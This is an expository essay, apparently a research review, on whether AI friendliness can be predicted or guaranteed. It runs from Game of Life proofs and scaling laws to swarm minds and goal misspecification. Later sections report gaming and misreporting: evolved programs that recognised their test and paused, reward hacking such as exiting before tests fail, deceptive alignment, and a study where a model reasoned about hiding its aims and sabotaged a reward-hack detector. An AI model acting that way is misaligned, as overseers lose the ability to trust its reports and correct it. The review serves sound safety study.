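Even if Loosemore was right that no equation lists every regular form in the Game of Life, people can still prove things about all of its patterns, including ones nobody has seen. A cell's next state depends only on itself and its eight neighbours, so no influence can spread faster than one cell per step. The R pentomino, a five-cell pattern that grows irregularly, fits inside a square three cells wide. After 100 steps on an otherwise empty grid, everything it has produced must lie inside a square 203 cells wide, and anything more than 100 cells from the original square cannot be affected by it in that time. The proof doesn't require knowing what the pattern does in the meantime.

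So even when we can't derive all of a system's behaviour, it may still be possible to prove that it has one chosen property. Wilson was asking for a proof of this kind about an AI's optimisation target. The speed limit in the Game of Life follows directly from the form of the rules, but many more interesting properties don't. For example, no general method can tell whether an arbitrary pattern will eventually die out, because the Game of Life can imitate any computer. Nobody has shown that "goes on benefiting people" follows from an AI's rules as directly as the speed limit follows from the Game of Life's. Designers can still choose the rules with the proof in mind, as chip-makers do.

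Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, examines a more general argument for unpredictability. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram claims that some processes are "computationally irreducible", meaning that nobody can find out the result faster than by going through the steps. Tabatabaei Ghomi considers several precise versions of this claim and finds that they rule out only very demanding kinds of prediction, such as prediction for all cases, over unlimited time or with perfect precision, none of which weather forecasters attempt.

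Shortcuts can also be easy to miss. In one of Tabatabaei Ghomi's examples, a bacterium and its descendants all divide once per generation and none die. Counting every division takes 2ⁿ − 1 additions for *n* generations, or 1,048,575 for twenty. Doubling the total each generation takes only twenty steps, and the formula 2ⁿ gives the total without calculating the intermediate generations.

Blurring is another kind of shortcut. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed that some apparently irreducible grid systems become predictable if one merges neighbouring cells into bigger ones. In Tabatabaei Ghomi's example, blurring may turn Rule 110, a one-dimensional relative of the Game of Life that can carry out any computation, into Rule 0, which makes every cell white. The result is easy to predict partly because it leaves out almost everything. Blurring would help someone predict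 friendliness if harm always showed up on a large scale, but not if the harmful act was one of the lost details.

In *Bounded Alignment* (2025), Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, applies the complex-systems argument to current AI. He argues that any AGI will be an autonomous complex adaptive system in a complex environment. Its makers can't foresee every situation, its values will be emergent, and it may change them as it learns. He concludes that complete alignment with human wishes is impossible even in principle, and that the best people can get is "bounded alignment", in which the system's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. He thinks we should expect no more of an AGI than of well-behaved humans and trained animals.

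Unforeseen situations aren't enough to establish this, because the speed limit in the Game of Life also holds in situations nobody foresaw. Minai also argues that autonomy, creativity and the other attributes that make an agent useful enable it to deceive and disobey. These attributes do make it able to, but it is less clear that it will want to. Minai's argument depends partly on his definition of general intelligence as an ability to exploit the environment on the agent's own behalf, which makes a conflict with obedience hard to avoid. It isn't obvious that a machine must fit that definition to do the whole range of human intellectual work.

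The comparison with animals also makes "almost always" sound safer than it is. A bad-tempered dog can bite only a limited number of people. If copies of one AI system make ten million decisions a day and 99.99% are acceptable, 1,000 decisions a day are still unacceptable. Because the copies share the same faults, many of these failures may happen at once.

### Knowledge that people typed in

In a mailing-list thread called *Why would AI want to be friendly?*, Eugene Leitl (2000) wrote that we have "every reason to presume" superintelligence won't come from explicit programming. His evidence was that the software industry wasn't improving at anything like a steady exponential rate. He thought the only visible routes to robust AI were to reproduce the brain's development in a machine or to breed programs with evolutionary algorithms.

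Leitl did not think this would be safe. Another member, J. R. Molloy, had suggested that people could breed AIs and terminate any that showed unfriendly tendencies. Leitl found this laughable. He appealed to undecidability, and argued that if people used enough copies for long enough, a hidden malignant tendency would emerge or a dangerous one would arise by mutation. He agreed with Loosemore about how to get intelligence but was at least as worried as Yudkowsky about the result.

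The best-known attempt to write down general knowledge by hand is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984. His team entered millions of common-sense facts and rules, of a kind too obvious to appear in encyclopaedias, hoping the system would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading. Cyc found some commercial uses, but four decades of work did not produce anything like a general intelligence.

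Cyc isn't a good test of Yudkowsky's own programme. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky criticised the idea of entering a huge number of common-sense facts and hoping that intelligence would emerge. He grouped it with copying the brain and rerunning evolution, as ways for people to believe they could build an AI without understanding intelligence. Nobody has built a general intelligence of the kind Wilson described, so that approach has no record of success and no real record of failure.

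In the same essay, Yudkowsky conceded that copying the brain or simulating evolution would eventually work, although simulating evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon. He did not concede this about another proposal on his list, buying a computer as powerful as the brain and running the most advanced neural network algorithms on it. Of the five proposals, this is the closest to what AI companies later did. He was right that ignorance of how a network solves a problem can't be what makes the network work, but that ignorance didn't prevent networks from working. One reader had warned him that some systems may be "a mass of details" that people can master only by mastering the details.

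In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, came to a similar view of the mind after looking back over 70 years of AI research. He found that researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of a subject into a system, which helped for a while, but then progress leveled off and a more general method that used much more computing power overtook it. In chess, deep search beat Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Search and learning from self-play succeeded in Go about twenty years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In vision, networks that learn their own features replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other shapes.

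People wrote Deep Blue's search procedure, and Sutton says that learning played little part in its chess victory, so his lesson isn't simply that training beats programming. Expertise about chess mattered less than expected. A sufficiently general handwritten method could also fit Sutton's lesson, and Wilson wanted roughly that kind of method. Sutton's examples also come from tasks where success is easy to score, such as winning a game or recognising a word. No similar score exists for friendliness, so these examples are much weaker evidence about how to achieve it.

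In late 2026 no hand-built system comes near the range of the leading trained models, which converse, write software and solve difficult mathematics problems. This shows that training got further first, given the money and hardware that people put into it, but it is weaker evidence that general intelligence cannot be designed by hand. As another reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out, Cyc and similar projects had always received a small share of research money and staff.

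### Systems that build themselves

Kristinn Thórisson, an AI researcher at Reykjavik University, agreed that hand-building had failed, but he didn't think training neural networks was the answer. In *A New Constructivist AI* (2012), he blamed "constructionist" methods for systems that were brittle and worked only in narrow areas, and complained that no existing architecture combined features such as system-wide attention, system-wide learning and analogy-making. In MIRI's *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI* (2014), he compared the designer under these methods to a construction worker who has to put every module in place by hand. He wanted systems that construct themselves. According to Computer Weekly, he expected a new paradigm to replace artificial neural networks over about three decades, so the success of trained models doesn't confirm his view.

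Even a self-constructing system needs a designer. Thórisson (2017), in *Machines with Autonomy & General Intelligence*, assumed that someone outside the system supplies its top-level goals, much as evolution gave animals drives to survive and reproduce. The designer has less to do but still sets the goals, which matter most for friendliness. Self-construction may also make setting them harder, because the designer has to do it before anyone knows what concepts the system will develop.

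Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, took the idea further. Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, described a "manual" path in which researchers discover all the building blocks of intelligence and then put them together. His incomplete list of candidates has more than fifty entries, while the notable efforts he cites had combined about six to thirteen. Fifty parts form 1,225 pairs, and a part that works well with one partner may work badly with another. Clune proposed an AI-generating algorithm that would do most of this work itself, and said that it would need three "pillars":

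- The algorithm searches for the architecture of the network, so that people don't have to design it.
- It also learns how to learn, rather than relying on a learning method that people have supplied.
- It generates the environments in which the system trains, such as virtual worlds, puzzles and other challenges. Clune considered this the hardest pillar and the least studied.

Clune was optimistic for two main reasons. Learned parts had kept replacing hand-made ones, and automatic search had recently found network architectures that beat human designs on standard image-recognition tests. Evolution had also produced general intelligence once, although it needed "unfathomable amounts of computation". Clune thought his path was more likely than the manual one to produce general intelligence first, but he was highly uncertain.

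Today's language models don't quite fit either path. People designed their architecture, the transformer, and chose the training method. Attention, the transformer's central component, is on Clune's list of building blocks. Companies didn't need an algorithm to invent a rich training environment at the start, because they could use an enormous amount of human writing. A few general, human-designed parts and a great deal of training went further than either side had expected.

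Clune accepted that his approach raises safety questions of its own. He thought an AI-generating algorithm would probably produce a complex machine whose inner workings people don't understand, and that different runs would lead to different kinds of intelligence, including "alien cultures". This variety would be useful to scientists, who could compare many minds to learn which features intelligence needs and which are accidental. But the more the results vary between runs, the harder it is to predict from one friendly system whether the next will be friendly.

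### Forecasts without derivations

One possible answer to Yudkowsky's demand for a useful prediction, given in *Complex systems research as a field (and its relevance to AI Alignment)*, is that similar scaling laws apply to living organisms and growing cities. In mammals, for example, energy use rises roughly with body mass to the power of three-quarters, so an animal 10,000 times heavier than another uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. Biologists found this by fitting a curve to measurements of animals, not by deriving it from the behaviour of cells.

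Neural networks follow similar curves. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls smoothly as the model grows. With enough data and training, the loss *L* depends on the number of weights *N* roughly as

*L* ∝ 1 / *N*^0.076

Making a model ten times bigger therefore lowers its loss by about 16%. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that, before GPT-4's final weights existed to be examined, it had accurately forecast the model's final loss from smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

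This doesn't refute Loosemore's argument if he meant only that people can't derive global behaviour from local rules, but it does if he meant that global behaviour is unpredictable. He had himself noted that the same large-scale patterns appear in systems with very different local rules, and such regularities make it possible to forecast from a curve.

However, loss is an average over a huge amount of text, so it is a poor guide to any particular ability. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) used "emergent" for the sudden jumps in ability that Krakauer and colleagues later questioned, and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. For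 example, suppose a ten-symbol answer earns a mark only if every symbol is right. If a model gets each symbol right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of a mark is *p*¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each symbol right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

On an all-or-nothing score, a model that improves steadily on single symbols will seem useless for a long time and then suddenly competent. Someone who tracked the single symbols could have predicted the jump, which removes much of the mystery. But the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters for safety, since a program for breaking into a computer, for example, either works or it doesn't. To forecast when a model will be able to write such a program, people need to know which gradual measure to follow and what level is enough.

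Later work suggests that scaling laws often fail to predict performance at specific tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing data on predicting this performance from a model's loss. Only 39% of cases closely fitted a linear scaling law, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely.

A forecast of friendliness would face the same difficulty, and would also need a measure of friendliness that meant the same thing in small and large models. Even a clear trend could mislead. The GPT-4 report describes a task called hindsight neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by what people knew when they made it rather than by how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on the task, but GPT-4 got almost everything right. A measure of honesty that had been rising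 steadily could likewise start to fall.

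## Could an emergent mind be more stably friendly than a designed one?

Loosemore thought absolute guarantees of friendliness were impossible. But he argued that an emergent mind with good motives would be harder to corrupt than a designed one, because its motives wouldn't depend on any single statement that a programmer could get wrong.

### Motives made of weak constraints

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, contrasted two kinds of mind. One, which he called "Canonical Logical AI", stores its knowledge and goals as statements made of symbols with clear meanings. One of its goals might be "maximise human happiness". A utility function scores how desirable each possible state of the world is, and the AI does whatever it expects to produce the highest score.

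His alternative, "Swarm Relaxation Intelligence", consists of many small units that needn't represent anything in particular. Each unit keeps adjusting its state to fit its neighbours as well as it can. The links between units are weak constraints, so the system can violate any one of them if enough others conflict with it. The same process of adjustment produces both the system's thoughts and its motives.

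The paper's title refers to an imaginary AI that tries to maximise human pleasure and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. A logical AI could rank that plan highest if its goal statement mentions only pleasure. In a swarm system, the plan might satisfy the constraints about pleasure but break hundreds of others about consent, family, work and what people say they want. The most attractive part of Loosemore's idea is that nobody would have to foresee the drip and write a rule against it.

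A toy system shows how settling can protect a motive. Take five units, each linked to the other four and set to either "help" or "harm". A unit switches only if most of the other four differ from it. If all five start at "help" and a fault flips one or two of them, those units switch back. But if a fault flips three at once, the other two switch as well, and the system is then as stable at "harm" as it was at "help". Settling preserves whichever motive most of the units hold, so a swarm mind still has to start with good motives.

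Loosemore (2011), in *Safety of human-like motivation systems*, a post to the Extropy mailing list, had made three claims about an AGI of this kind that starts out with empathy for people:

1. If it wants to help people because it feels that it belongs with them, it can develop only new ideas about how to behave that are consistent with that motive.
2. If it could redesign itself, it would want to keep its motives consistent with the original ones, so they would not drift.
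3. Random damage, such as a cosmic ray hitting the hardware, would be very unlikely to leave it with different, violent motives. He compared this to a cosmic ray giving someone a working third arm.

The second claim doesn't favour emergent minds in particular. Yudkowsky had made much the same argument about designed minds when he said he wouldn't take a pill that made him enjoy murder. A swarm might tolerate mistakes better, since a slightly faulty redesign would leave most of the constraints in place to restore the rest.

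Loosemore did not always think that an AI's motives would remain stable. In *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)* (2005), he argued that if an AI understood its own motives and could switch them on and off, its final motives were "quite probably not determined by the motivations it starts with". He gave his own temper as an example. He sometimes shouted at his son under stress, regretted it, and would have removed his anger permanently if he could. He attributed this wish to self-knowledge alone. It seems at least as likely that it came from affection for his son, in which case his other motives were correcting the one that conflicted with them, as his 2011 theory would predict. In 2005 he still expected a good outcome, but only because he thought an AI with no motive except curiosity would be "slightly inclined" towards compassion.

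### How likely is it that most constraints fail?

Loosemore attributed the stability of such a mind to its "very large number" of constraints, but he gave no calculation. Suppose there are 1,001 constraints, each fails independently with probability 0.1, and the system turns bad only if a majority fail. On average, about 100 would fail, but a majority requires at least 501. The chance that a particular set of 501 all fail is 0.1⁵⁰¹, or 10⁻⁵⁰¹, and there are about 5 × 10²⁹⁹ such sets. Multiplying the two gives an upper limit of about 5 × 10⁻²⁰² on the probability that the system turns bad, which is effectively zero.

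If a single shared cause has a 0.01 probability of corrupting all the constraints together, the chance that a majority fail is about 0.01, and adding another million constraints would not lower it. In an intermediate case, the constraints fail in 11 independent blocks of 91, and each block fails as a whole with probability 0.1. The system is then only as safe as one with 11 constraints.

| How the 1,001 constraints fail | Chance that a majority fail |
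|---|---|
| Each independently, with probability 0.1 | below 10⁻²⁰⁰ |
| In 11 independent blocks, each with probability 0.1 | about 0.0003 |
| All together, from a shared cause with probability 0.01 | about 0.01 |

The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the constraints being independent, but Loosemore himself called them "mutually-reinforcing". In the toy system, reinforcement repaired small faults but also spread the large one through the whole system. A cosmic ray is a favourable example for him because it damages only one spot, whereas a mistaken reward during training or a bad redesign can affect every constraint at once. Researchers have also found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can shift many of its other traits, which suggests that those traits are not independent.

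The majority rule may also be too lenient. Some theorists think human values are so fragile that losing even one could be disastrous. If an AI's friendliness depended on five particular constraints, each with a 10% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failing would be about 41%, however many other constraints the AI had.

Designers can also use redundancy. They could store a thousand copies of a goal statement and repair any that differ from the rest. This would correct damage from a cosmic ray, but not a goal that was badly worded from the start. A swarm's constraints could handle that problem better if they came from varied experience and had different flaws. Any such advantage in a real system would depend on how much its constraints have in common.

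### Telling things apart and sorting them

The argument about literal-minded AI started with Yudkowsky's claim that a machine with a hard-wired liking for smiles might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) called this scenario inconsistent in *Two draft papers*, an email exchange with Yudkowsky. He said it assumed an AI intelligent enough to rule the world but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley face from a human being.

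Yudkowsky answered that an AI can easily tell two things apart, since their pixels differ, but it also has to sort them into "smile" and "not a smile" the way people would, and the pictures don't contain that information. In an example from his essay *Magical Categories*, an AI learns from three smiles that people have labeled positive and various frowns, cats, boats and cars that they have labeled negative. It is later shown a molecular smiley face. Classifying the face as a smile or as not a smile would fit the training examples perfectly either way.

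The number of possible categories grows extremely fast with the number of features. If pictures differ in only three yes-or-no features, there are eight kinds of picture and 2⁸, or 256, ways to sort them into two groups. Labels for six of the eight kinds still leave four ways that fit. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images, and the number of ways to sort them is 2 raised to that number. Which way of sorting the AI learns depends on the biases built into its learning method.

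Hibbard replied that people constantly rely on agreeing with one another about categories. An intelligent enough AI would learn human categories if it were rewarded for agreeing with people, and people overwhelmingly agree that a smiley face isn't a human. He also thought nobody could prove that an AI would stay friendly forever, so "more likely" was about the strongest claim anyone could make.

Hibbard's view on learning categories has held up well. Today's chatbots have learned from human writing to use most everyday categories much as people do, and they can easily explain why a galaxy of smiley faces wouldn't make anyone happy. But Yudkowsky also argued that even an AI that recognised human smiles perfectly could, if it valued them and was powerful enough, force people's faces into permanent smiles and then mass-produce the faces.

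### Can an AI doubt its own conclusions?

Loosemore sided with Hibbard and blamed these scenarios on a hidden assumption he called the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He argued that the Maverick Nanny story works only if the AI would answer that it doesn't care when its programmers say its drip plan is the result of a design error. Yet an intelligent AI, in his view, would know that its symbols fit the world loosely, that its probabilities contain errors and that limited computing power makes it cut its reasoning short. He thought no coherent mind could know this and still treat its conclusions as beyond question, and that a logical AI would notice the contradiction and turn itself into a swarm system.

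The usual reply is that the AI may have made no mistake by its own standard. A salesperson on commission can understand that the company wants satisfied customers and still sell them things they don't need. Similarly, the AI can learn from the programmers' protest what they meant by "happiness", but if its goal is to raise a measure of pleasure, the drip still raises it. Doubting its reasoning would help if it were wrong about what the drip does, but would give it no reason to change its goal or to become a swarm.

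This reply shows that understanding people isn't enough to make a system care about what they want, but a system that understands them might still care if its makers manage to give it the right goal. A machine described in Scientific American has only one purpose, to realise human values, but it starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from people's choices. It has a reason to let people switch it off, since their wish to do so is evidence that it is about to do something they don't want. Someone would have to design this uncertainty in deliberately, so swarm minds aren't the only kind that could doubt themselves.

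Loosemore also suggested "checking code" that compares the AI's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called a similar idea extremely good, but warned that an AI whose goal was to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore asked why it would do that before checking whether they minded. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the essay, adds that designers could rank efficiency below the other goals. These points answer the brain-rewiring scenario as Yudkowsky described it, but a clever AI could still get approval by subtler means, such as describing its plan in a flattering way.

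In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015), Kaj Sotala agreed with a point in Loosemore's paper after much discussion with him. Sotala had done research for Yudkowsky's institute and had defended some of the claims Loosemore attacked. He imagined programmers giving an AI increasingly hard tasks, from stacking blocks and turning off the lights to writing a sonnet and discussing its wording. Doing these properly requires knowing a great deal about what people mean. An AI that ignored enough context to choose the dopamine drip would have failed much earlier, perhaps by writing a sonnet when someone asked it to move a block.

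Sotala then separated two claims that he thought *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, by Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, had conflated. One is that an AI can harm people merely by being indifferent to things they care about, much as builders destroy anthills. He thought most people would accept this. The other is that giving an AI the right values is extremely difficult, even for people who try hard. He no longer held the strong form of this claim, partly because learning algorithms had picked up complex concepts as a side effect of simple language tasks. He defended a weaker version, that human values are harder to learn and adopt than most other concepts.

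His main reason was that values might leave many "degrees of freedom", so an AI could behave well in every test and still extend its values to new situations in ways most people would reject. The two-weight network had the same problem on a tiny scale. Sotala also described a person with strong psychopathic traits who had long believed that crying was just a strategy for winning sympathy. This person was still socially successful and even charismatic, so convincing behaviour doesn't require the usual motives.

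Goertzel had proposed the opposite in his Value Learning Thesis. If people teach a system human values consistently and thoroughly while it grows from below human intelligence to human level, and it has little computing power to spare, it will very probably act on those values when it reaches that level. This is plausible, but the thesis only covers development up to human level, and Yudkowsky worried mostly about what happens afterwards. Sotala ended up fairly optimistic. He thought some of humanity's brightest minds could probably solve the problem if they took it seriously and were cautious.

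### Seven billion examples

Loosemore also argued for swarm minds on the grounds that they already exist. He counted "precisely zero" logical AIs with general intelligence and about seven billion swarm intelligences, namely people. He thought having no examples was a poor basis for claims about what a logical AI would inevitably do.

Humans are an awkward example of safety, though. When someone asked Loosemore in 2011 whether he was implying that humans are safe, he said no, and called this a "mild understatement". He explained that evolution gave us selfish and aggressive modules as well as altruistic ones. An AGI wouldn't need the selfish and aggressive ones, he argued, and without them it would be "an altruistic saint". But nobody has ever seen a mind like that, so there are also no examples of the design he recommended. He acknowledged in the longer essay that nobody had yet built a swarm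 AGI system of any kind.

It also isn't clear that anyone could leave the bad modules out. The design needs motives that are separate enough to select at the start but too entangled to lose later. If motives are spread across a large number of weak constraints, aggression may share many of them with courage or the urge to protect others. If aggression sits in a module that people can remove cleanly, altruism may too, and a fault or an attacker could then remove it.

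Sotala, citing the adage that power corrupts, raised the possibility that many people haven't fully adopted humane values and behave well because society rewards and punishes them. If so, the fairly decent behavior of billions of people is weak evidence of how a swarm mind would behave once nobody could hold it to account.

### Better odds instead of guarantees

Similar doubts led two other supporters of emergence, Goertzel and Pitt, away from human-like motives. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), they accepted that nobody could guarantee friendliness and tried to make it significantly more likely than not. They thought proving friendliness would need big advances in mathematics, a formal definition of friendliness and a formal description of the environment. Their examples came from OpenCog, an open-source AGI project they worked on.

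Goertzel and Pitt chose a more explicit design for their system's goals than Loosemore did. They pointed out that people often abuse unchecked power and that nobody knows what a human-like motivation system would do in a much more intelligent mind with a different body. They recommended a few stable "top goals", from which the system would derive its own subgoals. To make the top goals harder to remove, they would embed each one in a network of related concepts, which partly preserves Loosemore's idea. They admitted that other processes in the system might still make it act against its stated goals.

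They wanted people to fill in the ethical content by teaching the AI. They also matched different kinds of ethical understanding to different kinds of memory, so the AI might recall a similar case, mirror another person's feelings, reason from a principle or act from habit. In their plan, human players would share a game world with the AI, reward or reproach it and explain why. The AI would also watch how the players treated one another, so teachers would have to follow their own principles.

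| Proposal by Goertzel and Pitt | Resemblance to present practice |
|---|---|
| Build in the ability to acquire many kinds of ethical knowledge | Partial: models learn a lot about ethics from text, but nobody engineered separate faculties for it |
| Provide rich ethical teaching suited to each stage of development | Close: developers train models with human ratings and written principles, though not in childlike stages |
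| Create stable goals in a hierarchy | Partial: developers rank their own rules above users' requests, but training has to instil the ranking |
| Keep early self-improvement slow and involve people in it | Partial: people supervise the AI systems that help build new ones, but competition discourages slowness |
| Link AGI closely to the "Global Brain" of people, computers and the internet | Close: models learn from the internet, search it and talk with enormous numbers of people |
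| Help people with opposing views reach a consensus on values | Slight: developers have tried public consultation on a small scale |
| Create a community of AGIs that support and correct one another | Partial: some developers use models to monitor other models |
| Advance AGI software and ethical theory together | Partial: companies do safety research, but theory lags behind the software |
| Develop advanced AGI sooner rather than later | Close in effect: companies are moving fast, though mostly for other reasons |

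Chatbot training most resembles Goertzel and Pitt's proposals in teaching and social contact. They suggested that a wide variety of people could give an AGI ethical training at the same time, for example by meeting characters it controlled in virtual worlds. Companies likewise combine the judgments of many raters, though the raters mostly judge written answers instead of sharing a world with the AI. The success of today's chatbots doesn't show how much the proposals help. Goertzel and Pitt thought it seemed impossible to estimate how far their approach would improve the odds of a good outcome, so it doesn't give even a rough bound on the probability of failure.

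The independence problem also applies to the community of AGIs. Members can correct one that goes wrong only if they don't have the same fault, and copies of one model share the same training. Goertzel and Pitt also conceded that a community offers no protection against a member that rapidly outgrows the rest while its ethics change. They thought mutual correction would work better if AGIs could easily inspect one another's minds, which would be easier with explicit knowledge than with the kind Loosemore's swarms would have.

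In their last proposal, they shared Yudkowsky's concern about cheap hardware but drew the opposite conclusion. Since better computers and tools would make later progress faster, they wanted serious AGI work to begin while progress was still slow enough for ethical theory to keep up. OpenCog never became a general intelligence, and the rapid progress came from large neural networks once the hardware was available. It is hard to say whether an earlier start would have helped, because lessons from OpenCog's explicit goals might not have applied to networks without explicitly written goals.

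## Does an evolved or trained system pursue the goal it was selected for?

Goertzel and Pitt meant to write down OpenCog's goals. The makers of an evolved or trained system instead choose a score, and the process keeps or strengthens whatever scores well. The resulting system often does roughly what its makers wanted. But selection and training respond only to scored behaviour, so a high score can't guarantee that the system has the intended goal.

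### Why a high score doesn't settle the goal

Suppose engineers train delivery robots in a building where the post room is behind the only blue door. One robot heads for post rooms and another heads for blue doors. They take the same turns in every run and get perfect scores, so a genetic algorithm can't select between them. Gradient descent wouldn't turn one into the other either, because the loss is at its minimum for both and its slope is zero. The robots behave differently only when someone moves them to a building where the blue door leads to a stairwell. Chance determines which goal a robot ends up with, just as it determined the two unscored bits in the ten-bit search.

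A score can separate two goals only in situations where they recommend different actions. If a fraction *d* of training runs contain such a situation, the chance that *n* independent runs include none of them is

(1 − *d*)ⁿ

If *d*, the chance that a training run includes a revealing situation, is 1 in 1,000, the chance that none of 10,000 runs includes one is about 1 in 22,000. If *d* is zero, more training never helps. The variety of training therefore matters more than its length, although a single revealing situation may not be enough to change what the system has learned.

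The makers can go wrong in two ways. They may score the wrong thing, so that the best-scoring behaviour is one they don't want. Or they may score the right thing in situations that are too similar, so that the system learns a goal that matches theirs only in those situations.

### What evolved to fit the score

Researchers who evolve programs have reported many cases in which the score they used rewarded something other than what they wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts, including these three.

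| Intended goal | How the computer scored or filtered candidates | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual creatures that travel over land (Karl Sims, 1994) | Average ground speed over ten simulated seconds | Tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them turning somersaults |
| A repaired version of a faulty sorting program | Tests of whether the output was in order | A program that always returned an empty list, which counted as being in order |
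| Self-copying programs that don't get any faster at copying themselves (Charles Ofria) | A separate test that removed any mutant faster than its parent | Programs that recognised the test's inputs and stopped copying during the test |

The creatures evolved to fall because the score rewarded falling, and falling was easier to evolve than walking. They didn't want to fall, and the behavior didn't require them to want anything.

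Better scoring can fix such problems, sometimes after several attempts. Sims let each creature settle before measuring its speed. Peter Krcah wanted creatures that jump, so he scored the greatest height reached by a creature's centre of gravity. Some creatures evolved into motionless towers. He then scored the height of whichever block had started nearest the ground. This produced creatures shaped like a heavy head on a long pole, which tipped over and swung the foot of the pole into the air. Their scores were nearly ten times better. He discovered the trick only by watching them.

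Ofria's case is the most relevant to friendliness, because he was selecting against a trait and it survived because it didn't show up in the test. He first changed the test's inputs to resemble those of the normal environment. The programs then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, at random. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying speed in the normal environment and removing any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors. Nobody had built these programs to deceive, and they were far too simple to understand that they were being tested.

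The stories don't show how often such things happen, because Lehman and colleagues chose them from 90 submissions for being surprising. But the researchers say a mismatch between the intended and the actual score is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises people.

### Goals learned in training

Unlike these programs, a trained system might represent a goal internally. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible actions or plans for ones that rate highly on an objective represented inside it. By this definition, a bottle cap isn't an optimiser, even though it keeps water in the bottle, because it doesn't search for anything. Gradient descent is one, since it searches for weights that lower the loss. If the network it produces also searches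 for ways to reach a goal, the paper calls that network a "mesa-optimizer". The network's objective may differ from that of gradient descent.

In one of the paper's examples, engineers train a robot to clean floors, and it learns the goal of sweeping dusty floors as often as possible. During training, this gets the floor clean and earns a good score. But if the robot later finds a way to scatter the dust again, it will do so to have more to sweep.

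The paper also described a more worrying possibility, which it called deceptive alignment. Suppose a system cares about what happens after training, understands what its trainers are selecting for, and expects the threat of modification to end eventually. Behaving well until then is a good way to protect its goal, whatever that goal is. Systems with many different goals would therefore take the same actions when scored, and more varied training situations might not separate them if the systems could recognise those situations as training. In 2019 this argument was purely theoretical.

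It is still uncertain whether today's language models carry out this kind of internal search, but an older experiment shows that a learned goal can go wrong without it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and earns a reward by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level, picking it up mainly when it was in the way.

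The score in CoinRun rewarded exactly what the researchers wanted, which was reaching the coin, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every training level. When the researchers moved the coin in a small share of those levels, the failure became much less common, as expected from the formula. They could do this only because they had thought of the other goal. Listing every goal that fits a system's training is much harder when the system has learned from most of the internet.

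### Learning to cheat, and what else comes with it

Current language models learn many of their skills by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program scores, such as writing code that passes tests. Exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task is called reward hacking, and such flaws are common. During the training run described in *Avalon-M1* (2026), developers made 305 fixes across 114 collections of training tasks, some of which had leaked the answers. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), on another model, reports a tendency towards reward hacking in early experiments. For example, a model asked to repair a bug might download a later version of the software that already contained the repair. The developers used a separate "hack agent" to look for exploits, and kept fixing the tasks until it found no more.

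A model rewarded for cheating at programming tasks might learn something more general from it, which is a larger worry than the cheating itself. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They took a pretrained model, which had only learned to predict text, and told it about some exploits through specially written documents or its prompt. They then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training where those exploits worked. One exploit made the program exit before any test could fail.

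The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, and at about the same point its behaviour got worse on tests unrelated to cheating. When they asked about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about how to hide its real aims. When asked to help build a detector for reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools.

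Three countermeasures worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and "inoculation prompting", which meant adding a line to the training prompt saying that exploiting the scoring was acceptable in this case. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated over 99% of the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The likely explanation is that human writing links forbidden cheating, but not permitted cheating, with generally bad character, so rewarding a model for forbidden cheating makes it behave badly in other ways too. If so, the effect of a reward depends on what the model associates with the rewarded act as well as on the act itself.

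Attempts to reproduce the result in 2026 have had mixed success:

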